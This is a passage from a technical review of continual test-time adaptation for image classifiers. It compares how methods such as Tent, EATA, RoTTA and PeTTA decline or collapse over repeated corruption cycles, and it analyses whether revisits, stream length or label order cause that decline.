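Papers in this field use "collapse" in two senses. In one, a result has collapsed if its accuracy is lower than the source model's. Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026) use this criterion in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* and credit it to the paper that introduced RDumb. Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026) also use it in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*. Tent's continual run on CIFAR-100-C collapsed in this sense.

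Hoang and colleagues define collapse by lost classes instead. A model has collapsed if there is some set S of classes that still occur in the stream but that the model has stopped predicting:

Pr(true class in S) > 0, while Pr(predicted class in S) → 0

They regard this state as irreversible unless something restores the source weights. In a label-correlated stream, the probabilities are meaningful only over a whole corruption or cycle, because even a healthy model predicts no ships in a batch without any.

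Whether ROID collapsed on CIFAR-10-C may depend on the definition. Its error was 72.7% in both the first and last cycles, compared with 43.5% for the source model, so under the below-source definition it had collapsed before the first revisit. Hoang and colleagues describe it as stable but unable to adapt to the stream. They do not report how often it predicted each class, so it is not certain whether it collapsed under the lost-classes definition, although nothing in its level error curve suggests that classes were disappearing.

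In tests by Guha Majumdar and Saha, the model with re-estimated statistics scored slightly below the source model on the mildest brightness corruption in CIFAR-10-C. Its accuracy must still have been above 90%, since its error on brightness is below 10% even at severity 5. A model that never predicts one of ten equally common classes cannot exceed 90%, so this one still predicted all ten classes despite scoring below the source. The result also suggests that the below-source definition of collapse needs a margin, since few people would call a loss of less than one point a collapse.

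Accuracy can also improve even though the adapted model never predicts one of the classes. Suppose a model never predicts "deer" but is right on 85% of the images in the other nine classes. Its accuracy is 76.5%, about 20 points above the source model's on CIFAR-10-C at severity 5, so the adaptation would seem successful if accuracy were the only measure.

### Error over 20 cycles

The table gives the errors that Hoang and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10-C in five of the 20 cycles, with the average over all 20.

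| CIFAR-10-C | Cycle 1 | Cycle 5 | Cycle 10 | Cycle 15 | Cycle 20 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 43.5% | 43.5% | 43.5% | 43.5% | 43.5% | 43.5% |
| EATA | 81.6% | 88.9% | 89.6% | 89.3% | 89.4% | 88.8% |
| CoTTA | 82.2% | 88.2% | 88.9% | 89.1% | 89.3% | 88.3% |
| MECTA | 72.2% | 87.0% | 88.8% | 88.7% | 88.8% | 86.9% |
| RMT | 77.5% | 75.5% | 75.3% | 75.7% | 75.8% | 75.8% |
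| ROID | 72.7% | 72.7% | 72.8% | 73.0% | 72.7% | 72.7% |
| RoTTA | 24.6% | 38.2% | 54.1% | 61.7% | 70.3% | 51.3% |
| RDumb | 31.1% | 31.9% | 32.1% | 31.9% | 32.4% | 31.9% |
| PeTTA | 24.3% | 22.4% | 22.8% | 22.6% | 23.0% | 22.8% |
| TRIBE | 15.3% | 16.7% | 18.0% | 18.2% | 18.0% | 17.5% |

RoTTA is the clearest case of a method that works at first and then fails. In the first cycle it nearly halves the source model's error. It is still slightly better than the source model in the sixth cycle, with 42.8% error, but worse from the seventh, with 46.2%. By the last cycle it labels almost every animal "deer" and uses "airplane" for vehicles. It must still predict other classes sometimes, because it is right on 29.7% of the images, and a model that predicted only two classes could be right on at most 20%.

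The results for EATA and CoTTA are less informative about repetition. Both methods already had an error above 80% in the first cycle, and random guessing among ten classes has an error of 90%. They had failed on the label-correlated stream before any corruption returned, and in the later cycles their error only rose from there to the level of random guessing.

On ImageNet-C several of the same methods behave quite differently.

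| ImageNet-C | Cycle 1 | Cycle 5 | Cycle 10 | Cycle 15 | Cycle 20 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 82.0% | 82.0% | 82.0% | 82.0% | 82.0% | 82.0% |
| CoTTA | 98.6% | 99.5% | 99.7% | 99.6% | 99.7% | 99.5% |
| EATA | 60.4% | 79.1% | 96.9% | 98.7% | 99.0% | 89.0% |
| MECTA | 77.2% | 88.9% | 90.4% | 90.8% | 90.8% | 89.0% |
| RoTTA | 68.3% | 68.4% | 96.6% | 99.0% | 99.6% | 87.9% |
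| TRIBE | 63.6% | 69.6% | 79.8% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 84.4% |
| RDumb | 72.2% | 72.2% | 73.0% | 73.3% | 73.1% | 72.8% |
| RMT | 72.3% | 68.8% | 70.2% | 75.6% | 74.7% | 71.8% |
| ROID | 62.7% | 62.5% | 62.6% | 62.5% | 62.5% | 62.4% |
| PeTTA | 65.3% | 59.4% | 60.0% | 60.6% | 60.2% | 60.5% |

EATA has the lowest error of any method in the first cycle and improves slightly in the second, to 59.3%. Its error then rises by 3 to 7 points in each of the next six cycles and exceeds the source model's in the sixth cycle. RoTTA also improves at first, reaching 61.8% in the third cycle, but its error jumps from 82.7% in the seventh to 95.1% in the eighth. TRIBE's error rises slowly for ten cycles, then goes from 79.8% to 96.5% in two. EATA's failure would be easier to catch early than RoTTA's or TRIBE's, because their largest increases happen within a cycle or so.

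ROID stays between 62.3% and 62.7% throughout. It is the best of the existing methods over the whole run on ImageNet-C but far worse than no adaptation on CIFAR-10-C, so stable results on one benchmark do not guarantee a useful model on the other.

In Hoang and colleagues' results, MECTA is stable only on CIFAR-100-C, where its error went from 44.8% to 44.2%. Its error rose by 16.6 points on CIFAR-10-C and 13.6 points on ImageNet-C, yet they list it with RMT and ROID as stable. The other results on CIFAR-100-C resemble those above. RoTTA's error rose from 35.5% to 84.5% and CoTTA's from 53.4% to 97.6%. TRIBE's rose from 33.8% to about 45% by the fifteenth cycle and stayed there, slightly below the source model's 46.5%.

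### Level curves that come from resetting

A method that repeatedly resets to the source model cannot drift far, so its error curve is almost guaranteed to be level. Hoang and colleagues built their version of RDumb on RoTTA and varied the interval between resets. On CIFAR-10-C, the average error was 31.9% when they reset the model after every 1,000 images, 26.0% after every corruption, and 24.8% after every cycle.

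Resetting RoTTA after every cycle is a useful reference because nothing the model learns in one cycle affects the next. It is equivalent to running the first cycle 20 times. A method that keeps its weights between cycles should have a lower error than this if what it learned is useful. PeTTA's error is lower by 2.0 points on CIFAR-10-C and by 7.1 points on ImageNet-C, where RoTTA with resets has an error of 67.6%. PeTTA differs from RoTTA in other ways too, but its own error on ImageNet-C falls from 65.3% in the first cycle to 59.1% in the fourth, which also suggests that keeping the weights helps. Resetting exactly at the end of a cycle also requires knowing when the cycle ends, and a deployed system would not have that information.

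The name RDumb can refer to different reset schedules. Lim and colleagues reset after every 1,000 batches of 64 images, an interval 64 times as long as the one in the tables above. This gives a method far more time both to learn and to go wrong.

### Longer runs

TRIBE has the lowest error on CIFAR-10-C in all 20 cycles, so that table alone favors it over PeTTA, whose error is about 5 points higher on average. When Hoang and colleagues extended the run to 40 cycles, TRIBE's risk of collapse became clearly visible. The shorter runs had hinted at it, since TRIBE's error rose slowly from 15.3% to 18.0% on CIFAR-10-C and it failed suddenly on ImageNet-C. PeTTA's average error over 40 cycles was 22.9% on CIFAR-10-C, practically unchanged, and 61.0% on ImageNet-C, compared with 60.5% over 20. If the first half of the longer ImageNet-C run matched the earlier one, the second half averaged about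 61.5%. That is a small deterioration, and Hoang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee that no error accumulates.

Sójka and colleagues found the same dependence on length in methods with a slowly moving teacher. They argued against the view, which they attribute to the survey by Maharana and colleagues, that such a teacher is enough to prevent collapse. To isolate the teacher's effect, they reduced two methods to their losses. One is CoTTA's consistency loss between student and teacher, and the other is a contrastive loss, which pulls together the features of two altered versions of the same image and pushes apart those of different images. They ran each loss with the usual moving teacher and with a teacher whose weights never change, and took the predictions from the student. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet-C, where the source model's accuracy is 18.0%.

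| Loss | Teacher | One pass | Average over 20 cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Moving | 27.3% | 7.9% |
| Consistency | Fixed | 28.8% | 31.3% |
| Contrastive | Moving | 35.5% | 22.1% |
| Contrastive | Fixed | 35.4% | 36.9% |

With the contrastive loss, the choice of teacher hardly matters after one pass, but the fixed teacher is 14.8 points ahead over 20 cycles. With the consistency loss and a moving teacher, if the first cycle matched the single pass, accuracy must have averaged about 7% over the other 19 cycles. Accuracy began to decline after two cycles with one loss and after three with the other.

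Even 20 repetitions were too few to judge one setting correctly. Sójka and colleagues slowed CoTTA's teacher so that each update closed a ten-thousandth of the gap to the student instead of a thousandth. This slower teacher did better than the fixed one over 20 repetitions of ImageNet-C but significantly worse over 100.

The update rule shows roughly how long the teacher's starting weights keep their influence. If the teacher keeps a fraction a of its weights at each update, the starting weights contribute a share of aⁿ after n updates. A cycle of ImageNet-C with 5,000 images per corruption and batches of 64 has about 1,185 updates. With a = 0.999, the share is about 31% after one cycle and negligible after 20. With a = 0.9999, it is still 9% after 20 cycles but less than 0.001% after 100. A run of fixed length is therefore a harder test for a fast-moving teacher than for a slow one.

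### Runs that stay level or improve

Other studies have repeated corruptions and found no decline. The shortest test is by Guha Majumdar and Saha, who ran a model on 256 batches of CIFAR-10-C at severity 5. The stream has six corruptions in blocks of 32 batches, followed by a second block each of Gaussian noise and motion blur. The model adapts to other corruptions for 160 batches before each of these two returns.

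| Method | Gaussian noise, first and second visit | Motion blur, first and second visit |
|---|---|---|
| Re-estimated statistics | 72.46% and 72.46% | 85.94% and 85.94% |
| EATA | 72.46% and 72.46% | 86.04% and 86.04% |
| Tent | 74.37% and 76.37% | 86.52% and 86.67% |

None of the three methods declined on the second visit, but only Tent's result is useful evidence about whether errors accumulate. Re-estimated statistics cannot accumulate errors, and their identical scores on both visits suggest that the same batches came back. EATA's filter had probably rejected nearly every image in this implementation.

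Tent's accuracy on Gaussian noise may have risen 2 points between the first and second visits because that corruption opened the stream. Tent started from the source model on the first visit and had already adapted over 192 batches by the second. On motion blur, which came second in the stream, the gain was only 0.15 points. The published accuracies all correspond to whole numbers of correct images out of 2,048, which implies batches of 64 and a stream of about 16,000 images. Hoang and colleagues used more than 180 times as many images on the same benchmark. The result is good evidence that Tent keeps its accuracy when a corruption returns once after a short absence, but little evidence of how it performs over 20 cycles.

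The experiment by Lim and colleagues is closer in form. They looped four ImageNet-C corruptions (Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise and contrast) 20 times at severity 5. They chose these because the source model, a ResNet-50, is less than 10% accurate on each, which keeps the difficulty roughly constant. Its average accuracy over the four is 3.1%. The table gives accuracy, so higher is better.

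| Method | Cycle 1 | Cycle 5 | Cycle 10 | Cycle 15 | Cycle 20 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoTTA | 18.8% | 33.5% | 36.6% | 37.2% | 37.2% | 34.4% |
| RMT | 27.6% | 40.0% | 41.8% | 42.0% | 42.1% | 40.2% |
| EATA | 31.3% | 37.0% | 36.8% | 36.5% | 36.4% | 36.3% |
| ROID | 35.3% | 38.0% | 38.1% | 38.2% | 38.0% | 38.0% |
| ROID with ASR | 35.7% | 41.0% | 42.2% | 42.1% | 43.0% | 41.6% |
| PeTTA | 11.9% | 12.7% | 12.7% | 12.8% | 12.4% | 12.7% |
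| RoTTA | 12.5% | 19.9% | 19.3% | 16.2% | 13.0% | 17.6% |

CoTTA nearly doubles its accuracy, with most of the gain in the first eight cycles, and then levels off at about 37%. ASR, the method Lim and colleagues propose, resets only the layers nearest the output when predictions concentrate in a few classes. With ASR, ROID keeps improving almost to the end. PeTTA's accuracy is as steady here as in its original paper, but about a third of what ROID reaches.

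The loop can expose a collapse. When Lim and colleagues replaced ROID's loss with COME, which is meant to minimize entropy more cautiously, accuracy was 5.0% in the first cycle and 0.08% in every later cycle. Random guessing among 1,000 classes would give 0.1%.

RoTTA, the important exception among the methods in the table, climbs to 21.9% accuracy in the seventh cycle and then loses accuracy in each of the remaining 13. It stays well above the source model's 3.1%, so it has not collapsed by the below-source definition. ViDA, in the same comparison, has collapsed by that definition because it drifts from 3.09% to 2.84%. The definition works poorly when the source model is this weak, because almost any decline still leaves a method above the source model's accuracy.

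### Differences between the set-ups

CoTTA misclassifies 98.6% of ImageNet-C images in the first cycle of one of these studies but improves for 20 cycles in another. The table lists the main differences between the two studies.

| Study | Corruptions | Cycles | Images in the run | Label order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoang and colleagues, CIFAR-10-C | 15 | 20 | 3,000,000 | Correlated, δ = 0.1 |
| Hoang and colleagues, ImageNet-C | 15 | 20 | 1,500,000 | Correlated, δ = 0.1 |
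| Lim and colleagues, ImageNet-C | 4 | 20 | 400,000 | Not specified for this loop |
| Guha Majumdar and Saha, CIFAR-10-C | 6, of which 2 return | 1⅓ | About 16,000 | Not specified |

The amount of adaptation in a cycle varies between experiments. Each cycle has 20,000 images in Lim and colleagues' experiment and 75,000 in Hoang and colleagues' ImageNet-C experiment, so 20 of the shorter cycles equal a little over five of the longer ones. This difference doesn't by itself explain why the results disagree. EATA's error had already risen from 60.4% to 79.1% after five of the longer cycles, but over the shorter cycles it ended lower than it began.

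The choice of corruptions in the shorter loop may also help. Three of the four are kinds of noise, and what a model learns from one should help with the other two. The loop is therefore similar to a long exposure to noise, interrupted by the contrast corruption. With the full list of 15, the model must also handle blurs, weather effects and digital distortions.

The studies also differ in how they chose settings. Lim and colleagues ran all the methods in one code base. They tuned ASR on 5% of one stream from Continually Changing Corruptions, a benchmark in which ImageNet-C corruptions fade into one another, and kept those settings for every test with the same type of network. This avoids tuning on the loop itself, but the tuning benchmark includes all four of the loop's corruptions. Guha Majumdar and Saha used one fixed setting per method. Because the studies differ in so many ways, comparing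 them cannot show which difference determines whether a method declines.

### What one average conceals

Many papers summarize a repeated run by its average error. In the ImageNet-C experiment of Hoang and colleagues, EATA and MECTA have the same average error, 89.0%. EATA's error was more than 20 points lower than the source model's in the first two cycles, but EATA was useless by the end. MECTA's error was slightly lower than the source model's in the first cycle only, and then levelled off at about 91%. Someone who could restart the system every day would have good reason to use EATA and little reason to use MECTA.

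The average also depends on where the run stops. Over its first ten cycles on CIFAR-10-C, RoTTA has an average error of 39.7%, better than the source model's 43.5%, although its error in the tenth cycle alone is 54.1%. Over 20 cycles its average rises to 51.3%, worse than the source model. Lim and colleagues ran some methods on CIFAR-10-C for 1,000 cycles and compared them by their averages over the whole run. The warm-up at the start barely affects such an average, but a method that was mediocre throughout can have the same average as one that was excellent for several hundred cycles and then failed.

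Reporting the first and last cycles alongside the average, as Lim and colleagues do in their main comparison, helps reveal steady trends but misses reversals. RoTTA's accuracy in their loop was 12.5% in the first cycle and 13.0% in the last, which looks stable. The average of 17.6% shows that accuracy was higher in between, but not that it was still falling when the run ended.

Periodic resets cause a different problem, because a method's accuracy in the final cycle then depends on how recently it was reset. In Lim and colleagues' loop, a cycle has about 315 batches, and RDumb resets after every 1,000 batches, or roughly once every three cycles. When RDumb is applied to ETA, accuracy follows a sawtooth, with 36.8% in the third cycle, 30.7% in the fourth and 35.7% in the fifth. The run ends with cycle 20, just after a reset, where ETA with RDumb has an accuracy of 30.9% and plain ETA 35.8%.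 One cycle earlier, the resetting version was ahead, with 36.9% against 35.8%.

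## What causes the decline: revisits, stream length or label order

RoTTA's error on CIFAR-10-C rose from 24.6% in the first cycle to 70.3% in the twentieth. It is tempting to conclude that meeting the same corruptions again caused the rise. That conclusion rests on three premises:

1. The error is higher in later cycles than in the first.
2. The images are equally difficult in every cycle.
3. Nothing else that could raise the error differs between an early cycle and a late one.

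In the experiment by Hoang and colleagues, the error rose while the difficulty stayed constant, but the number of updates also grew. By the start of the twentieth cycle on CIFAR-10-C, a method that works in batches of 64 has already made about 44,500 updates. If the average update does a little harm, the error would also rise over an equally long stream in which no corruption repeated. In a looped run, the number of updates grows in exact proportion to the number of visits, so we can't separate their effects from the error curve alone. Hoang and colleagues cautiously describe the loop only as a simple way to extend the stream and reveal errors that accumulate.

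The stream groups images by class in every cycle, so grouping alone doesn't explain why the error is higher in the twentieth cycle than in the first. Grouping could make the error high from the start, and it could also affect how much harm each update does. If it does affect the updates, a model that declines on a repeated stream grouped by class might not decline on a repeated stream that is shuffled.

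### Collapse in a model with two clusters

To study how errors build up, Hoang and colleagues analysed a classifier simple enough for algebra. The data are single numbers from two classes, 0 and 1, and each class forms a bell-shaped cluster. The classifier stores an estimated mean and variance for each cluster and gives every new point the label of the cluster that makes it more probable. It starts with the correct values and then learns from its own labels. After each batch, the estimated mean m₀ of cluster 0 moves a small way towards the points that have just received label 0:

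m₀ ← (1 − α) · m₀ + α · (average of the points labelled 0)

The mean of cluster 1 and both variances follow the same rule. The update rate α corresponds to the slow teacher's update rate in methods such as RoTTA.

Let ε be the proportion of the points labelled 0 that really belong to class 1. (Hoang and colleagues call this the false negative rate, a name that more often means the proportion of class-1 points labelled 0.) If μ₀ and μ₁ are the true means, the average of the points labelled 0 is

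(1 − ε) · μ₀ + ε · μ₁

With no mistakes this equals μ₀, and m₀ stays where it belongs. With mistakes, the average lies closer to μ₁ and draws m₀ in that direction. The analysis allows mistakes in one direction only, so every class-0 point gets label 0. If class 0 makes up a proportion p₀ of the data, the proportion of all points labelled 0 is then p₀/(1 − ε), and the expected step is

change in m₀ = α · p₀/(1 − ε) · [(1 − ε) · μ₀ + ε · μ₁ − m₀]

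The table shows five steps with μ₀ = 0, μ₁ = 2, p₀ = 0.5 and α = 0.05, the values Hoang and colleagues used in their simulation. The rising values of ε are invented for illustration. The last column shows what would happen if ε stayed at 0.1.

| Step | ε | Points labelled 0 | Their average | m₀ after the step | m₀ with ε fixed at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 55.6% | 0.2 | 0.006 | 0.006 |
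| 2 | 0.2 | 62.5% | 0.4 | 0.018 | 0.011 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 71.4% | 0.6 | 0.039 | 0.016 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 83.3% | 0.8 | 0.070 | 0.021 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 100% | 1.0 | 0.117 | 0.026 |

In the second step, for example, m₀ moves by 0.05 × 0.625 × (0.4 − 0.006), or 0.012. If ε stays at 0.1, m₀ rises slowly to 0.2 and stops there. If ε reaches 0.5, every point gets label 0, so the classifier no longer predicts class 1, and m₀ moves toward 1, the average of all the data.

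Wrong labels tend to raise ε by themselves. When the two clusters have the same estimated width, the boundary lies halfway between the estimated means. Moving m₀ from 0 to 0.2 shifts the boundary from 1 to 1.1. If each cluster has a standard deviation of 1, the proportion of class-1 points on the wrong side rises from 15.9% to 18.4%. These extra mistakes enter the next average and pull m₀ further.

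The published condition for collapse is that, over some stretch of time,

p₁ ≥ ε > 1 − d/|μ₀ − μ₁|

where p₁ is the proportion of class 1 in the data and d is the distance from m₀ to μ₁ before the update. With the numbers above, the right-hand side equals m₀/2. The condition then means only that the points newly labelled 0 have an average above the current m₀. That is not enough for collapse, since a constant ε of 0.1 meets it at every step without ever taking m₀ past 0.2. Hoang and colleagues accordingly add that ε never decreases and finally reaches p₁. So the algebra describes what a collapse looks like, but whether ε really climbs that far is a matter for simulation.

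They drew 6,000 points, half from each class, and released them in batches of 10. In every batch they changed 10% of the correct class-1 labels to 0, to imitate the effect of a difficult test stream. Over the 600 updates, the classifier predicted class 0 more and more often, and the two clusters merged into one that covered all the data. Without the changed labels, the classifier stayed accurate and its clusters stayed close to the true ones, although the classes overlap so much that even the correct boundary at 1 mislabels 15.9% of the points. The changed labels cause the collapse because they all favour class 0, whereas the overlap produces equally many mistakes in both directions.

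The simulated stream has a single condition throughout, so no condition is ever revisited, yet the classifier still collapses. The equations include the class proportions, the distance between the clusters, the update rate and the proportion of wrong labels, but not the number of visits. If the same mechanism operates in real networks, the decline depends on the number of updates made with lopsided errors, and revisits matter only because they add more of these updates.

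The analysis also makes simplifications that limit how far it applies. It takes the lopsided errors as given instead of deriving them from corruption or label order. It assumes that class-1 points with the wrong label have the same average as the rest of class 1, which is 2 in the example. But the points that the classifier itself mislabels lie near the boundary and average about 0.5, so they shift the cluster they are wrongly assigned to much less. Each cluster also has its own parameters, whereas in a network, each image it learns from changes weights that all classes share.

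Two results from real networks nevertheless fit the mechanism. When RoTTA collapsed on CIFAR-10-C, the classes most likely to merge were those that the source model already represented by similar features, just as nearby clusters merge more easily. Limiting drift from the source model also helped. Adding a loss that keeps predictions close to the source model's lowered the average error of a stripped-down PeTTA over 20 cycles from 42.6% to 25.4%, though a fixed-strength penalty on weight changes lowered it only to 42.0%. These results support accumulated drift as the cause of collapse, but because they come from looped, label-correlated streams, they can't show what starts the drift.

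### Decline without a fixed cycle

A network's accuracy can start to fall while it adapts to one unchanging corruption, with no revisits. In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) ran ETA separately on each of the four extra ImageNet-C corruptions at each severity. ETA's accuracy peaked after about 12,500 images (about 200 updates), then fell more slowly than it had risen.

The same pattern appeared in a small model, with one normalization layer and one linear layer, that sorted points in a plane into two classes. Every update minimized entropy over the same balanced set of 300,000 points, so label order played no part. With moderate noise, accuracy rose and stayed high. With much stronger noise, it rose at first and then collapsed, because the model began using the direction of the noise to make confident but wrong predictions. Entropy minimization can therefore reach a good solution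 and then move on to a bad one. The weights grew as this happened. They also grew in a ResNet-50, but there the growth became visible only after accuracy had collapsed, so it would be a poor warning sign.

Press and colleagues built Continuously Changing Corruptions (CCC), the benchmark on which Lim and colleagues tuned ASR, to test for collapse over long periods. CCC applies two ImageNet-C corruptions to each photograph, one after the other. Each corruption has 21 strengths, from 0 to 5 in steps of 0.25, so each ordered pair of corruptions has 441 combinations of strengths. Press and colleagues measured a ResNet-50's accuracy on 5,000 photographs for every combination in every pair, which took more than 463 million corrupted images.

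These measurements let them change the corruption while keeping the difficulty almost constant. A transition from motion blur to Gaussian noise, for example, starts with motion blur alone. At each step, the program either weakens the blur by 0.25 or strengthens the noise by 0.25, whichever keeps the ResNet-50's accuracy closer to a target. Once the blur is gone, a transition from Gaussian noise to another corruption begins. The target accuracy is 34% for CCC-Easy, 17% for CCC-Medium and 2% for CCC-Hard. Each step lasts 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 images, depending on the run. Combining these three step lengths with three random orders of corruptions gives nine runs per difficulty. Each run has 7.5 million images, ten times as many as one pass through ImageNet-C at severity 5.

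The program draws the photographs at random, so the classes are mixed. Of the eight existing methods that Press and colleagues tested on CCC with a ResNet-50, only EATA and re-estimated statistics stayed more accurate than the source model at all three difficulties. With a vision transformer, EATA also fell below the source model, with 38.5% accuracy on CCC-Medium against 42.0%. Collapse can therefore occur without grouped labels or a fixed cycle.

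Results on CCC don't rule out a role for revisits, because corruptions return there too. On CCC-Medium, a transition takes about 34 steps on average. At 2,000 images per step, a run includes about 110 transitions, and each of the 15 corruptions comes up about seven times. The photographs also recur, with different crops and corruptions, because they come from ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. CCC does remove the regular order, and it seldom repeats a blend of corruptions exactly.

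CCC also differs from a single pass through ImageNet-C in more than length. ETA's accuracy was 43.8% on the single pass, where the source model's was 18.0%, but only 1.1% on CCC-Medium, where the source model's was 17.3%. If 1.1% is the mean over the whole run, ETA could have stayed near 39% (the accuracy RDumb maintained there by resetting ETA) for at most about 210,000 images, less than a third of the single pass it had completed without collapsing. In that case, the blended corruptions or the steady difficulty must have contributed to its early failure.

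Difficulty affects the decline. On CCC-Easy, in runs of the same length, ETA reached 41.4% accuracy and the source model 34.1%. This is consistent with the two-cluster model, in which a higher proportion of wrong labels does more damage per update.

RoTTA's results on two streams give some evidence that the number of updates causes the decline. In the looped ImageNet-C run, RoTTA's error first exceeded the source model's in the seventh cycle, after roughly 7,000 to 8,300 updates. Hoang and colleagues also ran RoTTA on CCC, which has no fixed cycle. Between updates 6,701 and 13,400 its error averaged 85%, just above the source model's 83%, and it rose to about 100% by update 40,200. So RoTTA became worse than the source model after a similar number of updates on both streams. The streams differ in many other ways, so the agreement could be a coincidence, but it would be hard to explain if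 the number of cycles caused the decline.

### A hundred million images without collapse

On CIFAR-10-C, Press and colleagues ran Tent, which has no protection against collapse, on an endless succession of the severity-5 corruptions. Tent had still not collapsed after 100 million images, equivalent to about 670 cycles. The protocol of Hoang and colleagues has 20.

The experiment shows that neither many revisits nor a very long stream is enough to cause collapse. However, Press and colleagues count a method as collapsed only when its accuracy falls below the source model's. In the single continual run of Wang, Fink and colleagues, Tent's error was about 23 points below the source model's, so Tent could have lost 20 points of accuracy without counting as collapsed. The experiment also covers only one method on one dataset. On CIFAR-100-C, Tent collapsed within a single pass.

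Press and colleagues do not state the label order of this run, but it was almost certainly shuffled. Tent withstood hundreds of revisits there, but on a label-correlated CIFAR-10-C stream it does worse than the source model within one pass, before any corruption is revisited. The method and dataset are the same in both experiments, so label order is the most obvious explanation for the difference.

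### The effect of grouped labels

Gong, Jeong and colleagues (2022), in *NOTE*, tested the effect of label order by running the same methods on shuffled and label-correlated streams. They used a ResNet-18, batches of 64 and a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1, with every corruption at severity 5 and no revisits. Their method, also called NOTE, normalizes each image separately and learns from a memory of 64 images balanced by predicted class. The table gives error rates on CIFAR-10-C.

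| Method | Shuffled | Label-correlated | Increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 42.3% | 42.3% | 0 |
| Re-estimated statistics | 21.6% | 73.4% | 51.8 |
| Tent | 18.8% | 76.4% | 57.6 |
| CoTTA | 17.8% | 75.5% | 57.7 |
| NOTE | 20.1% | 21.1% | 1.0 |

Grouping the labels is enough to make an adaptation method go from much better than the source model to much worse. Most of the damage comes from distorted batch statistics rather than from learning. Re-estimated statistics alone account for 73.4 of Tent's 76.4 points of error. Because this kind of error is present in the first batch and doesn't grow with time, it better explains why an error curve is high than why it rises.

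Further results from Gong and colleagues support this explanation. Most methods did worse with stronger correlation and better with larger batches, since a larger batch contains more classes. Normalizing each image separately, with no learning at test time, gave an error of 24.6% on both streams, but that network was also trained with the new normalization, so it isn't the same source model. The problem also occurs outside artificial streams. On consecutive frames from a driving dataset with simulated rain, re-estimating the statistics raised the error from 12.3% to 35.4%.

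CoTTA and EATA had error rates above 80% in the first cycle of Hoang and colleagues' CIFAR-10-C run, before any corruption had returned. Distorted statistics would also account for most of that error. RoTTA's results are better evidence about the effect of revisits because its normalization can handle grouped labels.

*GoTTA be Diverse* (Alhuwaider, Alsaedy and colleagues, 2026) also suggests that re-estimated statistics and learning each lower accuracy separately. Its experiment kept the label-correlated CIFAR-10-C stream and the adaptation methods fixed and varied only which 32 stored images the methods adapted on. The source model's accuracy was 56.5%. Re-estimating the statistics gave 24.8% without a memory and 76.1% with the best one, which stores images that differ from each other within each predicted class. Tent scored 14.8% without a memory and between 12% and 16% with every memory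 tested. EATA and SAR, two other entropy methods, stayed within about two points of 24.8% throughout. These nearly constant scores suggest that all three methods still normalized each incoming batch with its own statistics, whatever the memory contained. If so, learning would account for Tent's further loss of about ten points. The comparison doesn't show that balancing the classes is what repairs the statistics, because a memory that simply kept the latest images did as well (72.6%) as one balanced by class (72.5%).

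### Crossing label order with continual adaptation

Label order can't distort batch statistics in a network without batch normalization, so any remaining effect must act through learning. *The Batch Size Can Be One* (Hwang, Oh and colleagues, October 2026) reports an experiment on such networks, a ResNet-50 with group normalization and a vision transformer with layer normalization. Episodic and continual runs were each tested on shuffled streams and on class-blocked streams, in which all images of one class arrive before the next class begins. Images arrived one at a time, with one update per image and 50,000 images per corruption. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet-C at severity 5, averaged over ten random seeds. SAR, like EATA, skips uncertain predictions, and it also favours weights that are insensitive to small changes.

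| Network and method | Episodic, shuffled | Episodic, blocked | Continual, shuffled | Continual, blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Tent | 24.1% | 24.9% | 1.3% | 1.7% |
| ResNet-50, EATA | 38.2% | 30.8% | 27.3% | 7.6% |
| ResNet-50, SAR | 35.9% | 35.9% | 12.7% | 21.6% |
| Transformer, Tent | 51.0% | 51.1% | 47.9% | 48.9% |
| Transformer, EATA | 62.2% | 45.6% | 59.9% | 9.1% |
| Transformer, SAR | 57.8% | 44.6% | 59.2% | 50.4% |

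EATA's results on the transformer show why the two factors need to be tested in every combination. Continual adaptation lowers EATA's accuracy by 2.3 points when the labels are shuffled. Grouping the labels lowers it by 16.6 points when the source model is restored before each corruption. If these effects simply added up, accuracy with both would be about 43%, but it is 9.1%. Grouped labels therefore make each stretch of adaptation more harmful, and without restoration the harm accumulates.

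Label order, by contrast, makes almost no difference to Tent on either network, while continual adaptation ruins its accuracy on the ResNet-50. For SAR on the ResNet-50, blocking appears to help in the continual run, although accuracy there had a standard deviation of about 11 points across seeds. Whether label order causes collapse therefore depends on the method.

In a single pass over the shuffled continual stream, Tent's accuracy was 12.4% on Gaussian noise, the first corruption, and 0.7% on shot noise, the second. An episodic run reached 20.2% on shot noise. By the end of the first corruption, Tent had made 50,000 updates, more than twice as many as a method makes in all 20 ImageNet-C cycles of Hoang and colleagues. Each of Tent's updates used one image, with settings published for single-image updates, so the updates in the two evaluations aren't equivalent one for one. But the example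 shows that the number of images is a poor measure of how much a model has adapted.

The continual runs are longer than the episodic ones, and they also move from one corruption to another. A model that has adapted to noise may start badly on blur because of that change alone. Hwang and colleagues' experiment can therefore separate the effect of label order from that of continual adaptation, but it can't separate the effect of longer adaptation from that of changing corruptions.

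### What each design can identify

| Design | What it can identify | What it can't separate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 label-correlated cycles (Hoang and colleagues) | Whether error rises when difficulty stays constant | Revisits from updates; either from grouped labels, without a shuffled control |
| One unchanging corruption (Press and colleagues) | Whether decline can occur without changes or revisits | How much revisits would add |
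| CCC (Press and colleagues) | Whether collapse can occur without grouped labels or a fixed cycle; the effect of difficulty | Length from irregular revisits |
| 100 million CIFAR-10-C images (Press and colleagues) | Whether revisits and length are sufficient for collapse | The reason Tent survives |
| Shuffled and grouped streams (Gong and colleagues) | The effect of label order in one pass | Label order from revisits in a long run |
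| Episodic and continual runs, shuffled and blocked (Hwang and colleagues) | How label order and continual adaptation combine | Length from changes of corruption |

On this evidence, revisits are neither necessary nor sufficient for decline, but they could still make it faster or slower. Measuring this effect would take an experiment that varies revisits and label order independently while keeping the number of updates the same.

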